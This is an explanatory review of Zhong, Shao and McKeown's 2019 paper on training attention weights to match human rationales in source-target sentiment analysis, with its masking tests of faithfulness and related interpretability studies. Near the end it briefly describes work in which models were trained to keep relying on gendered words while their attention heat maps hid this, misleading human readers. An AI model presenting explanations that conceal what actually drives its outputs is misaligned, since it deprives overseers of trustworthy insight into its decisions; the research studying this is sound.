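# Ruiqi Zhong's 2019 paper on faithful attention for fine-grained sentiment analysis

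## The question the paper asked: do attention weights explain a model's decision?

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* is a natural language processing paper that Ruiqi Zhong, Steven Shao and Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University posted to the preprint server arXiv on 19 August 2019. It is about attention weights, the numbers in many neural networks that set how much each word position contributes to the network's summary of a sentence. Researchers often display these weights as a heat map and take the darkest words to be the reasons for the model's answer. Zhong, Shao and McKeown tested whether this interpretation was right for a model that predicts what one party in a sentence feels about, or does to, another. The wrong words often had high weights, so they trained the weights to match the words that human annotators had marked as reasons, and tested again.

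The model's scores rose on every task, by roughly four to eight points, but whether the weights had become good explanations depended on the data. In the GoodFor/BadFor corpus (GFBF), where annotators marked who helps or harms whom, the trained weights pointed to the word the model depended on most. In the Multi-Perspective Question Answering corpus (MPQA), where annotators marked who feels what about whom in news text, the trained weights looked more sensible to human raters than the untrained ones but still missed the words that drove the predictions. The abstract omits this second result. It states that attention trained on "concisely annotated human rationales" brings faithful explanations, and "concisely" is the only hint of the problem with MPQA, whose annotators marked longer stretches of text.

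The paper appears to have stayed a preprint. *Ruiqi Zhong*, his author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists only a different paper for 2019. A footnote promising to release the code "upon acceptance" suggests that the authors were aiming for a conference or journal. Zhong seems to have done the work as an undergraduate at Columbia University, whose *Student Awards* page lists him among the 2019 winners of a prize for computer science seniors, under the same university ID as in his email address on the paper. He was soon a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, according to a first-page note in the 2019 paper that the Anthology does list, Zhong, Chen and colleagues' *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*.

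### Who feels what about whom

Ordinary sentiment analysis labels a whole text positive or negative. That works well enough for a tweet, where the feeling is almost always the author's. News is harder, because a reporter may describe several people's feelings about several things in one sentence. The paper's task therefore specifies two parties in advance, and the model classifies only the sentiment between them.

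In the paper's example, "I respect my collaborator", "I" is the source, who holds the sentiment, and "my collaborator" is the target, toward whom it is directed. The label is positive, and "respect" is the rationale, the word an annotator marked as the reason for that label. The model receives the sentence and the positions of the source and target, and has to predict the label. If the pair is reversed, the label is ∅, for no relation, because the sentence gives no information about how the collaborator feels about the speaker. In the easier version of the task, every pair has a relation and the model only has to predict its polarity. The harder version includes the reversed and unrelated pairs, which the model must also identify as having no relation.

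In one MPQA sentence, the label and rationale depend on which holder and target are paired. A man named Ivashev regrets that people in some parts of the world are indifferent to American expansionism and do not condemn it. His attitude toward the fact he regrets is labelled negative, with "expressed regrets over" as the rationale. His attitude toward the United States is also labelled negative, but the rationale is a long clause surrounding the target. The annotators labelled the indifferent people's attitude toward the policies neutral. A heat map can explain any one of these three relations only if it changes with the pair. GFBF rationales are shorter, averaging under two words compared with more than four in MPQA. Where ObamaCare "will actually worsen" other problems for doctors, for example, the label is badFor and the rationale is the single word "worsen".

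### How a sentence becomes a set of weights

Zhong and colleagues started from a model that Yuhao Zhang and colleagues built in 2017 to extract relations between entities. It begins with two LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. One runs from left to right and the other from right to left. The model joins their states at each position into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word there and the words before and after it.

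Next the model computes a score for each position from the vector at that position, the network's final state, and the position's distances from the source and the target. These distances allow the weights to differ between two pairs in the same sentence. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. If "respect" had a score of 2 and the other three words of the example had scores of 0, softmax would give "respect" a weight of 0.71 and the others about 0.10 each.

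Finally the model multiplies each position's vector by its weight and adds up the results:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the vectors, a₁ to aₙ are the weights, and z is the summary of the sentence. A last layer turns z into a probability for each label. A weight of 0.71 does not necessarily mean that a word accounts for 71% of the model's decision, even though the classifier receives only z.

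Attention weights apply to vectors, and a vector can carry information about more than its own word. The vector at "my" comes from a left-to-right pass that has just gone through "respect", so it may already hold everything about "respect" that the classifier needs. The model also replaces the words of the source and the target with learned placeholders, which keeps it from learning that certain names tend to attract certain feelings. In "I respect my collaborator", that leaves "respect" as the only word the network processes as itself, so any evidence of a positive feeling must come from it. But the weights can still concentrate on "collaborator", and a heat map would then highlight a word that the network never received.

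The paper includes a similar example from GFBF: "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive." With untrained attention, which is learned only from the labels, the weight fell on "Medicare", the target. With trained attention, it fell on "hurt". A placeholder had replaced the word "Medicare", so the model with untrained attention cannot have been using that word. It may have been using "hurt" through the neighboring vector at the target's position.

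A word with hardly any attention weight can also decide the outcome. Masking "respect" would change the vectors at the other positions, and it would also change the weights, because every score depends on the network's final state. A word's own attention weight measures only one of the ways it can influence the prediction.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The paper distinguishes between the words people rely on when they judge a sentence, the words the model relies on, and the attention weights. Only the weights can be read directly. Human rationales approximate what people rely on. To test what the model relies on, the authors mask one word at a time, replacing it with an unknown-word token, and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. The word whose masking causes the largest fall is the most influential.

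An explanation is *plausible* if it looks sensible to people, and *faithful* if it reflects what the model relied on. Suppose the weights for the Medicare sentence single out "hurt", but masking "hurt" barely changes the model's confidence, while masking "expensive" lowers it sharply. Most readers would find the heat map plausible, but it wouldn't be faithful. Now suppose the weights single out "and", and masking "and" undoes the prediction. This explanation looks absurd but is faithful, and it is more useful for finding faults because it shows that the model has learned to rely on an irrelevant word.

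Zhong and colleagues expect a good enough model to rely on roughly the same words as people do, which would make a faithful explanation plausible too, but they cite earlier work on question answering as evidence that this expectation can fail. They also allow that a model "may hide a pathway separate from attention" that produces its predictions. If so, forcing the attention weights to match human rationales could improve the heat map without changing how the model makes its decisions. This is the main worry about their approach, and it is why they had to test faithfulness separately from plausibility.

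### Jain and Wallace's challenge

Six months earlier, Jain and Wallace (2019) of Northeastern University had made a general case against treating attention weights as explanations of a model's decisions in *Attention is not Explanation*. They observed that researchers often interpreted the weights this way and that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption behind it. They argued that if attention weights are faithful, words with high weights should also score high on other measures of importance, and substantially different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

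For the first check, Jain and Wallace used two measures of importance. Leave-one-out measures how much the model's output changes when a word is deleted, which is close to the masking test. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by importance and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They ran the gradient comparison on a recurrent network and on a much simpler "averaging" model, in which each position's vector depends only on the word at that position. Some of their mean correlations are below, with one figure for each of the two classes in a task.

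| Task | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, recurrent | Gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.34 means that attention and importance put two randomly chosen words in the same order about 67% of the time. At 0.05 the figure is under 53%, barely better than chance. The averaging column is the most informative because it shows that agreement rises steeply when the model doesn't mix information between neighbouring words. On the newsgroup posts, it rises from almost zero to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement, because it computes weights from vectors that any word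 in the text may have influenced, while the heat map assigns each weight to a single word. Zhong and colleagues also used a recurrent model.

The best-known example in Jain and Wallace's paper comes from the second check. A reviewer's long complaint about a film includes the words "what a waste of time". The model's output is 0.01, almost the most negative score possible, and the heat map highlights "waste", as one would hope. Jain and Wallace then left the rest of the model unchanged and substituted weights that highlighted "was" instead. The output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. Across their datasets, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They found very different weights for many texts.

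It is debatable how far this refutes attention as explanation, and Jain and Wallace raise several of the doubts themselves. Their importance measures are not ground truth, and the film review may contain more than one adequate reason for a negative verdict. The trained model may also hardly ever produce the substituted weights, a weakness that Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter pressed in a published reply. The doubt that matters most for the paper by Zhong and colleagues concerns Kendall's τ, which counts every word. Most words in a long text are irrelevant, so their order is more or less arbitrary, and that noise lowers the correlation. Jain and Wallace answer that noise should have lowered the other comparisons just as much, yet leave-one-out and the gradient agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention in the recurrent models. This is a good reply, though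 they concede that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the few top-ranked words.

Attention behaved as people assume it does in one task, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where changing the weights on positive cases did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a handful of words that almost determine the label by themselves. Zhong and colleagues thought sentiment between two parties was similarly dominated by a few words, so they dropped the full ranking and asked only how easily a person could use the weights to find the most influential word. This narrower question suits sentences whose label depends on a word like "hurt" or "worsen", but it would miss cases where a model depends on several words together.

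Untrained attention also failed the test with the new measure. But Jain and Wallace had mentioned, in one sentence of their related work, that tying attention weights to human rationales might be promising, and both corpora Zhong and colleagues were using already had rationales marked.

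## Training attention on human rationales: the method and its effect on accuracy

Zhong and colleagues started with a relation-extraction model, kept its architecture, and added one term to its training objective, a penalty for attention weights that differ from the annotator's rationale. The model needs rationales only during training.

### How the weights depend on the pair

The distances from the source and the target, which let the weights change with the pair, are negative for words before the span and zero inside it. In "I respect my collaborator", the word "I" has distances of 0 and −2, and "collaborator" has 2 and 0. (By the paper's formula the word just after a span also counts as 0, so "respect" has 0 and −1.) Each distance selects a vector, called a position embedding, from a table whose entries start out random and change with training. The score for position i is then

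uᵢ = v · tanh(W_h hᵢ + W_q h_q + W_s pᵢˢ + W_t pᵢᵗ)

Here hᵢ is the network's vector at position i, h_q is its final state, and pᵢˢ and pᵢᵗ are the embeddings of position i relative to the source and the target. The vector v and the four matrices are learned. The source and the target share one embedding table but have separate matrices, so being two words after the source affects the score differently from being two words after the target. Reversing the pair swaps the two position embeddings, which changes the attention weights.

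The position embeddings can affect the prediction only through the attention weights, because the model uses them nowhere else. The source and the target have different placeholders, which give the LSTMs a separate clue to their roles. The LSTMs also receive each word's part of speech and a sentiment score derived from Reddit news discussions, so the model has some indication from the start that "hurt" is negative. The model trains with a random 6% of words replaced by the unknown-word token, so it has already seen the token when the masking test uses it.

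### The attention loss

To compare a rationale with attention weights, the authors turn it into a set of weights too. If a pair has a relation, the target distribution A divides a total of 1 equally among the rationale words and gives every other word 0. A one-word rationale gets all the weight, and each word of a four-word rationale gets 0.25. If the label is ∅, there is no rationale, and A gives every word in the sentence the same weight. The full training objective is

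L = L_clf + λ · KL(A‖Â)

L_clf is the ordinary classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Â stands for the model's own weights, and λ sets how much the attention term counts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Â is from A:

KL(A‖Â) = Σ A(i) ln(A(i)/Â(i))

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Words with a target of 0 add nothing to the sum, so for a one-word rationale the divergence equals −ln of the attention weight on that word.

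The sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive" has nine words, and its rationale is "hurt". The weights below are invented, but they follow the pattern the paper reports for this sentence.

| Word | Target | Untrained attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| hurt | 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Medicare | 0 | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| medicine | 0 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| each of the other six words | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

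With untrained attention, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.00. With trained attention, it is ln(1/0.80), or about 0.22. The paper sets λ to 0.3, so the untrained weights add 0.90 to the loss, which equals L_clf when the model gives the correct label a probability of 41%. To lower this penalty, training adjusts each word's score in proportion to the gap between the word's target and its weight. In the untrained column, the gap is +0.95 for "hurt" and −0.55 for "Medicare", so the score for "hurt" rises fast and the score for "Medicare" falls.

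When the pair is reversed, Medicare becomes the source. The sentence contains nothing about what Medicare does to socialized medicine, so the label is ∅ and the target becomes 1/9 for every word. The divergence of the weights in the trained column rises from 0.22 to about 1.11. To do well on both pairs, the model has to concentrate its attention for the original pair and spread it out for the reversed one. This probably also helps it recognise ∅, since flat weights become a sign that nothing connects the two parties.

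Because the target divides attention equally among rationale words, the loss can penalize a model for focusing on the most important one. One MPQA sentence mentions China's "dissatisfaction over" the Taiwan issue, and the annotator marked both words. If the model put 0.90 of its attention on "dissatisfaction" and 0.01 on "over", the divergence would be about 1.66, although nearly all the attention would be on the word that matters. Splitting the same total evenly between the two words would reduce the divergence to 0.09. With rationales as long as MPQA's, the loss must often push attention onto words like "over".

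### Scores on the two corpora

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on two small corpora, MPQA and GFBF, each with and without the no-relation label (∅). A training set from MPQA had about 2,450 labelled relations and 17,000 ∅ pairs, and one from GFBF had about 700 and 2,300. Because ∅ pairs were so common, they used only some of them in training. They set aside a tenth of each corpus and ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, averaging the scores over the five splits.

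They measured accuracy when every pair had a relation, and the F-score when the model also had to recognise ∅. The F-score combines precision (the share of reported relations that are correct, label included) with recall (the share of real relations that the model finds and labels correctly). The last column shows how much better trained attention did than untrained attention on the tenth of the data they had set aside.

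| Task | Untrained attention | Rationales as a second task | Trained attention | Gain | Gain on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA with ∅ (F-score) | 32.7 | 34.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| MPQA without ∅ (accuracy) | 62.4 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| GFBF with ∅ (F-score) | 60.4 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| GFBF without ∅ (accuracy) | 80.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

All four gains over untrained attention were statistically significant (p < 0.002). The largest was on GFBF without ∅, where the error rate fell from 19.6% to 11.3%. Trained attention also beat three other kinds of relation extractor on every task. The model was still weak on MPQA with ∅, where its precision was about 36%. Most of the improvement on that task came from positive sentiment, whose F-score rose by 8.2 points, compared with 1.5 points for negative sentiment.

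The held-out gains are a useful but rough check against over-tuning. Judging by the size of the training sets, a tenth of GFBF holds only about 120 relations, so 9.2 points of accuracy would be about 11 relations. The paper calls the held-out improvements similar to those in cross-validation, which is fair for three of the tasks but a little generous for GFBF with ∅, where the gain dropped from 5.0 to 2.8.

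Trained attention might score higher simply because extra annotation helps, however the model uses it. The column for rationales as a second task tests this with a model that had the same rationales but learned to predict whether each word belonged to one, with nothing training its attention weights directly. It improved on untrained attention by 0.6 to 4.7 points but scored lower than trained attention on every task. Zhong and colleagues deliberately favoured this model in tuning. They tried eight weights for its extra loss on each task and even used test data from one fold to choose among them, while for trained attention they kept the first λ they tried. The advantage of trained attention therefore seems to come from training the attention weights themselves.

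It is less clear why training attention on rationales helps. The paper reports no baseline with uniform attention, in which every word has the same weight and the classifier receives a plain average of the vectors. Untrained attention on GFBF often favoured unhelpful positions, so a plain average might have done better without any rationales. Such a baseline would have shown how much of the gain came from attending to the right words and how much from no longer attending to the wrong ones.

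### How many rationales the model needs

Marking rationales is extra work for annotators, so Zhong and coauthors also trained models with all the labels but only a random sample of the rationales. To compensate, they scaled up the attention loss on the sampled sentences, so that with 4% of the rationales, each one counted about 25 times as much. Using 100 rationales raised the F-score by about 2.5 points, half the gain from using all of them, and each further batch added less.

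The paper's text equates 100 rationales with 4% of MPQA and 7% of GFBF, but the graph's caption gives 4% and 13%. The caption's 13% fits the data, because GFBF has roughly 700 relations and 100 of them is about 14%. The caption equates 7% of GFBF with 50 rationales, so the 2.5-point gain on that corpus may have taken only 50.

The ∅ pairs make it harder to tell how much these few rationales contributed. These pairs need no annotated rationale, and Zhong et al. kept their attention loss in full. A model with 100 rationales therefore also learned when to spread its attention from a large number of other examples. The smallest samples listed are 100 rationales for MPQA and 50 for GFBF, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the rationales from that of the ∅ pairs. In another comparison, a model trained on only 200 examples with all their rationales did worse than one trained on all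 the examples with 50 rationales for GFBF or 100 for MPQA, so a few rationales were a useful supplement to plenty of labels but could not replace them.

### Whether the gains held up elsewhere

By 2019, there was already evidence that training attention on human rationales does not always improve accuracy. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018), Bao, Chang and colleagues took networks already trained on other reviews and trained their attention on rationales for six beer and hotel review tasks, with 200 labelled examples per task. Accuracy rose on four tasks and fell by about a point on the other two. The largest gain was for beer aroma, from 69.9% to 76.5%. Bao and colleagues argued that raw rationales are poor targets because they weight every marked word equally and vary between annotators, whereas good attention is graded. They trained a separate model to convert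 rationales into graded weights, which worked better than the raw rationales on all six tasks.

The closest later test supports the 2019 result. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) cited the paper and added nearly the same KL term to BERT, a pretrained transformer. BERT has many sets of attention weights, while the 2019 model had one, so the researchers trained the average of the sets in BERT's last layer. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Here are the accuracies for three training set sizes.

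| Training reviews | No rationales | Rationales as a second task | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

Training attention again worked better than predicting rationales as a second task. The gain also shrank from 6.0 points to 2.9 as the data grew. The model did about as well with 600 reviews and their rationales as with 1,200 reviews without rationales. Bao and colleagues estimate that labelling with rationales costs roughly twice as much as labelling alone, so at this scale, spending an annotation budget on rationales or on more reviews would work about equally well.

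Results from reading comprehension were less encouraging. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, wrote that significant accuracy gains from explanations "have proven elusive". They trained a model to pick out the rationale and then predict from those words alone. This is a harsher use of rationales than attention training because it removes the rest of the text from the classifier's input. Compared with plain BERT, accuracy went from 68.1% to 67.0% on questions about short passages, from 90.2% to 90.7% on fact-checking, and from 89.7% to 87.8% on inference between sentences. On each task, the best of dozens of modified versions reached 71.2%, 91.5% and 90.1% respectively, and all three kept the unmarked words visible to the classifier. They found that leaving out a useful word did much more damage than including a useless one. They tested no sentiment task, and warned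 that rationales for sentiment might behave differently.

The broadest test is *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), which added an attention loss to four small transformers on 14 versions of six tasks. Averaged over three runs, the loss improved results on 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. That is 27 of 56 combinations, about what one would expect if the loss made no difference on average. Only about ten of the improvements were consistent by the paper's estimates of uncertainty, though some were large. BERT's F-score for recognising arguments rose by 14% when the test topics were new to it, but by only 1% when they were familiar.

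Kamp and colleagues found no reliable gain for any of the four models on film-review sentences, the task in this set most like the 2019 one. This does not necessarily conflict with the result for BERT on whole reviews. They trained on almost 7,000 sentences, while the earlier test used 600 to 1,200 reviews, and they derived the rationales from sentiment scores for phrases, not from reasons marked by annotators. They also trained only the last layer's attention and mostly kept default settings. In the 2019 model, everything the classifier received passed through a single set of weights. A transformer mixes information in many layers before the last one, which may be why correcting the final weights matters less.

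The loss has become standard under the name explanation regularisation. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz's *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) gives its general form as a classification loss plus λ times an explanation loss. In this form, attention is one possible measure of a word's importance, and KL divergence one possible measure of distance. According to Kamp and colleagues, the paper also found that guiding a model with rationales did not necessarily help on data from a new domain.

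An annotation budget could be spent on more labels instead of rationales. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, compared the two on cancer pathology reports, where a model had to identify the site of the primary tumour. They started with 87,252 reports and added 96,679 rationales, mainly as separate short training texts rather than as targets for attention. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8% in one model and from 90.0% to 90.4% in another. Adding the same number of labelled reports instead raised it to 90.3% and 90.8%. In a preliminary trial that used rationales to control attention, accuracy was 89.7%, against 88.1% for the basic model. However, that version also had an extra attention layer, and another model with added attention reached 89.8% without rationales. Metzner and colleagues recommend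 labelling more documents if accuracy is the goal. Their comparison matched the number of added texts but not the effort of annotating them, and it began with over a hundred times as many labelled examples as GFBF had.

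## Masking tests and human ratings: when trained attention was faithful and when it only looked right

Higher accuracy does not show that trained attention explains the model's decisions. To check whether it does, Zhong and colleagues had to find, without using the attention weights, which words the model relied on. They used a masking test to do this.

### The masking test

Let y be the model's confidence in its original prediction, and y₋ᵢ its confidence in the same label after word i is masked. The influence of word i is y − y₋ᵢ. Suppose the model is 95% confident that socialized medicine is bad for Medicare. If masking "hurt" lowers this to 55%, and masking any other word leaves it above 90%, "hurt" is the most influential word, with an influence of 0.40. The test doesn't use the correct label, so it also works when the model's prediction is wrong.

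Zhong and colleagues call the masking test LIME-based, but it is much simpler than LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME removes random sets of words from a text, often many at once, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the words with the largest coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in one timing example. The masking test needs only ten runs of the model for a nine-word sentence, and it most resembles the leave-one-out measure that Jain and Wallace compared with attention.

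### Probes-needed and mass-needed

A person who has only the attention weights could look for the most influential word by reading the words in order of weight, highest first. Probes-needed is the number of words they have read when they reach it, and mass-needed is the total weight on the words ranked above it.

In the example weights for the Medicare sentence, untrained attention gave "hurt" 0.05, behind "Medicare" with 0.55 and "medicine" with 0.10. If "hurt" is the most influential word, probes-needed is 3 and mass-needed is 0.65. The six other words with 0.05 don't affect either measure, because both count only words with strictly higher weights. Trained attention gave "hurt" 0.80, the highest weight, so probes-needed is 1 and mass-needed is 0.

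Mass-needed distinguishes a near miss from a bad one. If "hurt" ranked second to a word with an attention weight of 0.35 in one heat map and 0.90 in another, both maps would need two probes, but the second would be far more misleading. The paper's formula adds 1 to mass-needed, which looks like a mistake carried over from the formula for probes-needed, since every reported value is below 1.

### On GFBF, trained attention found the right word

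GFBF rationales are so short that the authors could use the same two measures for plausibility, looking for the rationale word instead of the most influential one.

| Word to find | Measure | Untrained attention | Trained on 100 rationales | Trained on all rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale word | Probes | 8.00 | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| Rationale word | Mass | 0.80 | 0.128 | 0.111 |
| Most influential word, prediction correct | Probes | 8.46 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
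| Most influential word, prediction correct | Mass | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Most influential word, prediction wrong | Probes | 8.71 | 3.24 | 2.68 |
| Most influential word, prediction wrong | Mass | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

With trained attention, a person would typically find the most influential word among the first two or three they looked at. Almost all of the improvement came from the first 100 rationales. Trained attention was less faithful when the prediction was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation, but it was still much more faithful than untrained attention.

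Zhong and colleagues argue that untrained attention was systematically wrong on GFBF, not just noisy. If the weights were unrelated to influence, the most influential word would be equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, and on average about half the attention would lie above it. The actual figure was 0.78, so the model seems to have directed attention away from the word it depended on. The Medicare sentence, which they call typical, shows the same pattern, with the attention on the target instead of "hurt". They add that the problem appeared "on some folds", so it may have depended on which part of this small corpus the model trained on.

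The comparison with 0.5 is weaker evidence of a systematic error than it looks, because 0.5 is the chance level only if attention is fairly even. If a model put all its attention on one random word of a 20-word sentence, mass-needed would average 0.95. Untrained attention also took fewer probes than chance would predict. The six GFBF sentences in the paper's appendix average about 23 words, and at that length a random order would take about 12 probes, compared with 8.46 for untrained attention. Untrained attention probably ranked the influential word a little better than chance but put most of its weight on a few wrong words. The best evidence for a systematic error is therefore the recurring attention to the target.

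### On MPQA, it only looked right

MPQA rationales were too long for this kind of search, so Zhong and coauthors asked crowd workers to judge plausibility. They sampled 40 examples from each of the five folds, keeping only cases where both models were right with confidence above 0.5. For each example, workers saw the two heat maps and judged whether each was a sensible explanation and, if both were, which was better. In about 700 evaluations, workers found trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and untrained attention 87.9%. They preferred trained attention in 34.7% of the evaluations and untrained attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied.

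In the masking test, finding the most influential word with trained attention took 16.98 probes on average, with a mass-needed of 0.688. A random order would take 17 probes in a 33-word sentence, and the Ivashev sentence has 35 words. If that length is typical, the weights barely helped to find the word that mattered most to the model, even though people thought more than nine in ten of the heat maps were sensible.

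The paper gives no masking results for untrained attention on MPQA. Trained attention was clearly unfaithful there, but it could have been more or less faithful than untrained attention.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the long rationales caused the problem, because they contain redundant words like the "over" in "dissatisfaction over". They suggest that annotators mark only the smallest set of words that determines the label. Their guess about the cause is reasonable, but they did not test it. They could have trimmed the MPQA rationales, or padded the GFBF ones with neighbouring words, and rerun the masking test.

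Redundant words inside a rationale cannot fully explain the average of 17 probes. If attention covered only a five-word rationale, finding an influential word among those five would take at most five probes. The higher average means that attention often missed the rationale or that the model often relied on a word outside it. Either noisy training targets or the difficulty of the task might cause these problems. The model was much less accurate on MPQA than on GFBF, and a model that makes so many mistakes may well depend on words that no annotator would mark.

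### What masking one word can miss

Some MPQA attitudes do not depend on any single word. Rationales for positive labels include "has no greater desire than" and "rubbed their palms at length". The first is positive only because "no", "greater" and "desire" combine, and it is hard to say which should count as most influential.

Redundant words cause a different problem. In a sentence like "The law will hurt and weaken Medicare," masking "hurt" leaves "weaken" in place, and vice versa, so neither change lowers the model's confidence much. Masking "will" might then lower it the most, and a heat map that highlighted "hurt" would count as unfaithful even though the model was using that word. LIME would be more likely to detect the influence of these words because some of its altered copies lack both. A word can also count as most influential in the masking test however small its influence, since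 the authors set no minimum.

Masking can also produce sentences unlike anything in the training data. Kamp and colleagues warn that removing or masking everything outside a rationale often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical text, which makes models behave irregularly. This problem should matter less here, because the test changes only one word and the 2019 model had seen many unknown-word tokens in training.

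It is also unclear whether, on GFBF, training moved the attention to words the model was already using or led the model to use the words that now received attention. The rise in accuracy suggests that the second happened at least in part. Zhong and colleagues could have checked by counting how often the most influential word was a rationale word before and after training. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to use rationales to explain a model they already have, because attention training replaces that model with a different one. It doesn't matter to someone using the new model, since the heat map fits that model either way.

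The crowd ratings cover a narrower set of cases than the masking results because they exclude every case that either model got wrong. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) made the same choice in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* They compared two convolutional networks that classified film reviews by weighting whole sentences. Only one of the networks learned its weights from human rationales. Workers saw each model's three highest-weighted sentences for 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. They preferred the rationale-trained model's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the other model's for 20%, and judged the rest equal. Excluding ties, the rationale-trained model was preferred in about 68% of the comparisons, close to the 66% for trained attention on MPQA.

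Strout and colleagues also looked at the reviews that both models got wrong. The rationale-trained model tended to highlight sentences that supported the mistake, while the other model highlighted more sentences that supported the correct answer. The researchers consider the sample too small for a conclusion. But if rationale training makes wrong answers look well supported, people may find errors harder to notice, and ratings of correct predictions would not reveal this.

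### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace

In the same month that Zhong and colleagues posted their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) criticized the other half of the case against attention, the experiments in which Jain and Wallace substituted different attention weights and got the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention weights are produced by a trained part of the model, so replacing them with arbitrary numbers breaks the connection that was supposed to make them explanatory. They also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one. For a film review of 179 words, the model combines 179 vectors into a single score, so it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same result.

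These objections hardly affect the masking evidence, because Zhong and colleagues changed the words and let the trained model compute its own weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found Jain and Wallace's correlations between attention and other measures of importance "convincing". Their second argument does apply to some extent. If two words would each justify a label, the masking test can still identify only one, and attention on the other would count as an error.

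In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every position the same attention weight and retrained the model. The F-score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes in hospital records, but only from 0.831 to 0.822 for film-review sentences (SST) and from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics. They concluded that nobody should try to settle the debate with tasks where attention adds so little. Zhong and colleagues left out this equal-weight baseline.

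Another test used attention weights to guide a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours. The table gives that model's F-scores with weights from four sources. The adversarial weights came from a recurrent model that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to copy the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
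|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On whole film reviews (IMDB), the adversarial model scored 0.905, as good as the original, but its attention weights were poor guides for the simple model. So ordinary attention had learned real information about which words matter. The exception was the anaemia data, where a few words nearly determine the label.

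This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but not that they are faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the weights capture word importance that does not depend on the model. Human rationales would probably guide the simple model well too, although they contain no information about how any network reached its answer. Trained attention on MPQA might pass this test and still fail the masking test. The adversarial models show that a network can keep its predictions while its attention changes a great deal, which is the separate pathway Zhong and colleagues worried about. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little attention on gendered words while still relying on them, and people who saw the heat maps believed gender played no part.

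### Later evidence on plausible and faithful attention

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) took up the MPQA result in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. They cite Zhong and colleagues as showing that attention can be plausible without being faithful, and their own results agree. Their main test of faithfulness, comprehensiveness, removes the top-ranked words in groups, from the top 1% to the top 50%, and averages the fall in the model's confidence. This avoids some of the problems with masking single words. On film reviews, the average fall was 0.129 when words were ranked by attention, 0.187 when ranked by LIME and 0.058 in random order. On fact-checking, attention did about as well as a random order, at 0.037 against 0.034, while LIME reached 0.212. Attention agreed with the human rationales better than LIME did on film reviews, although LIME was more faithful.

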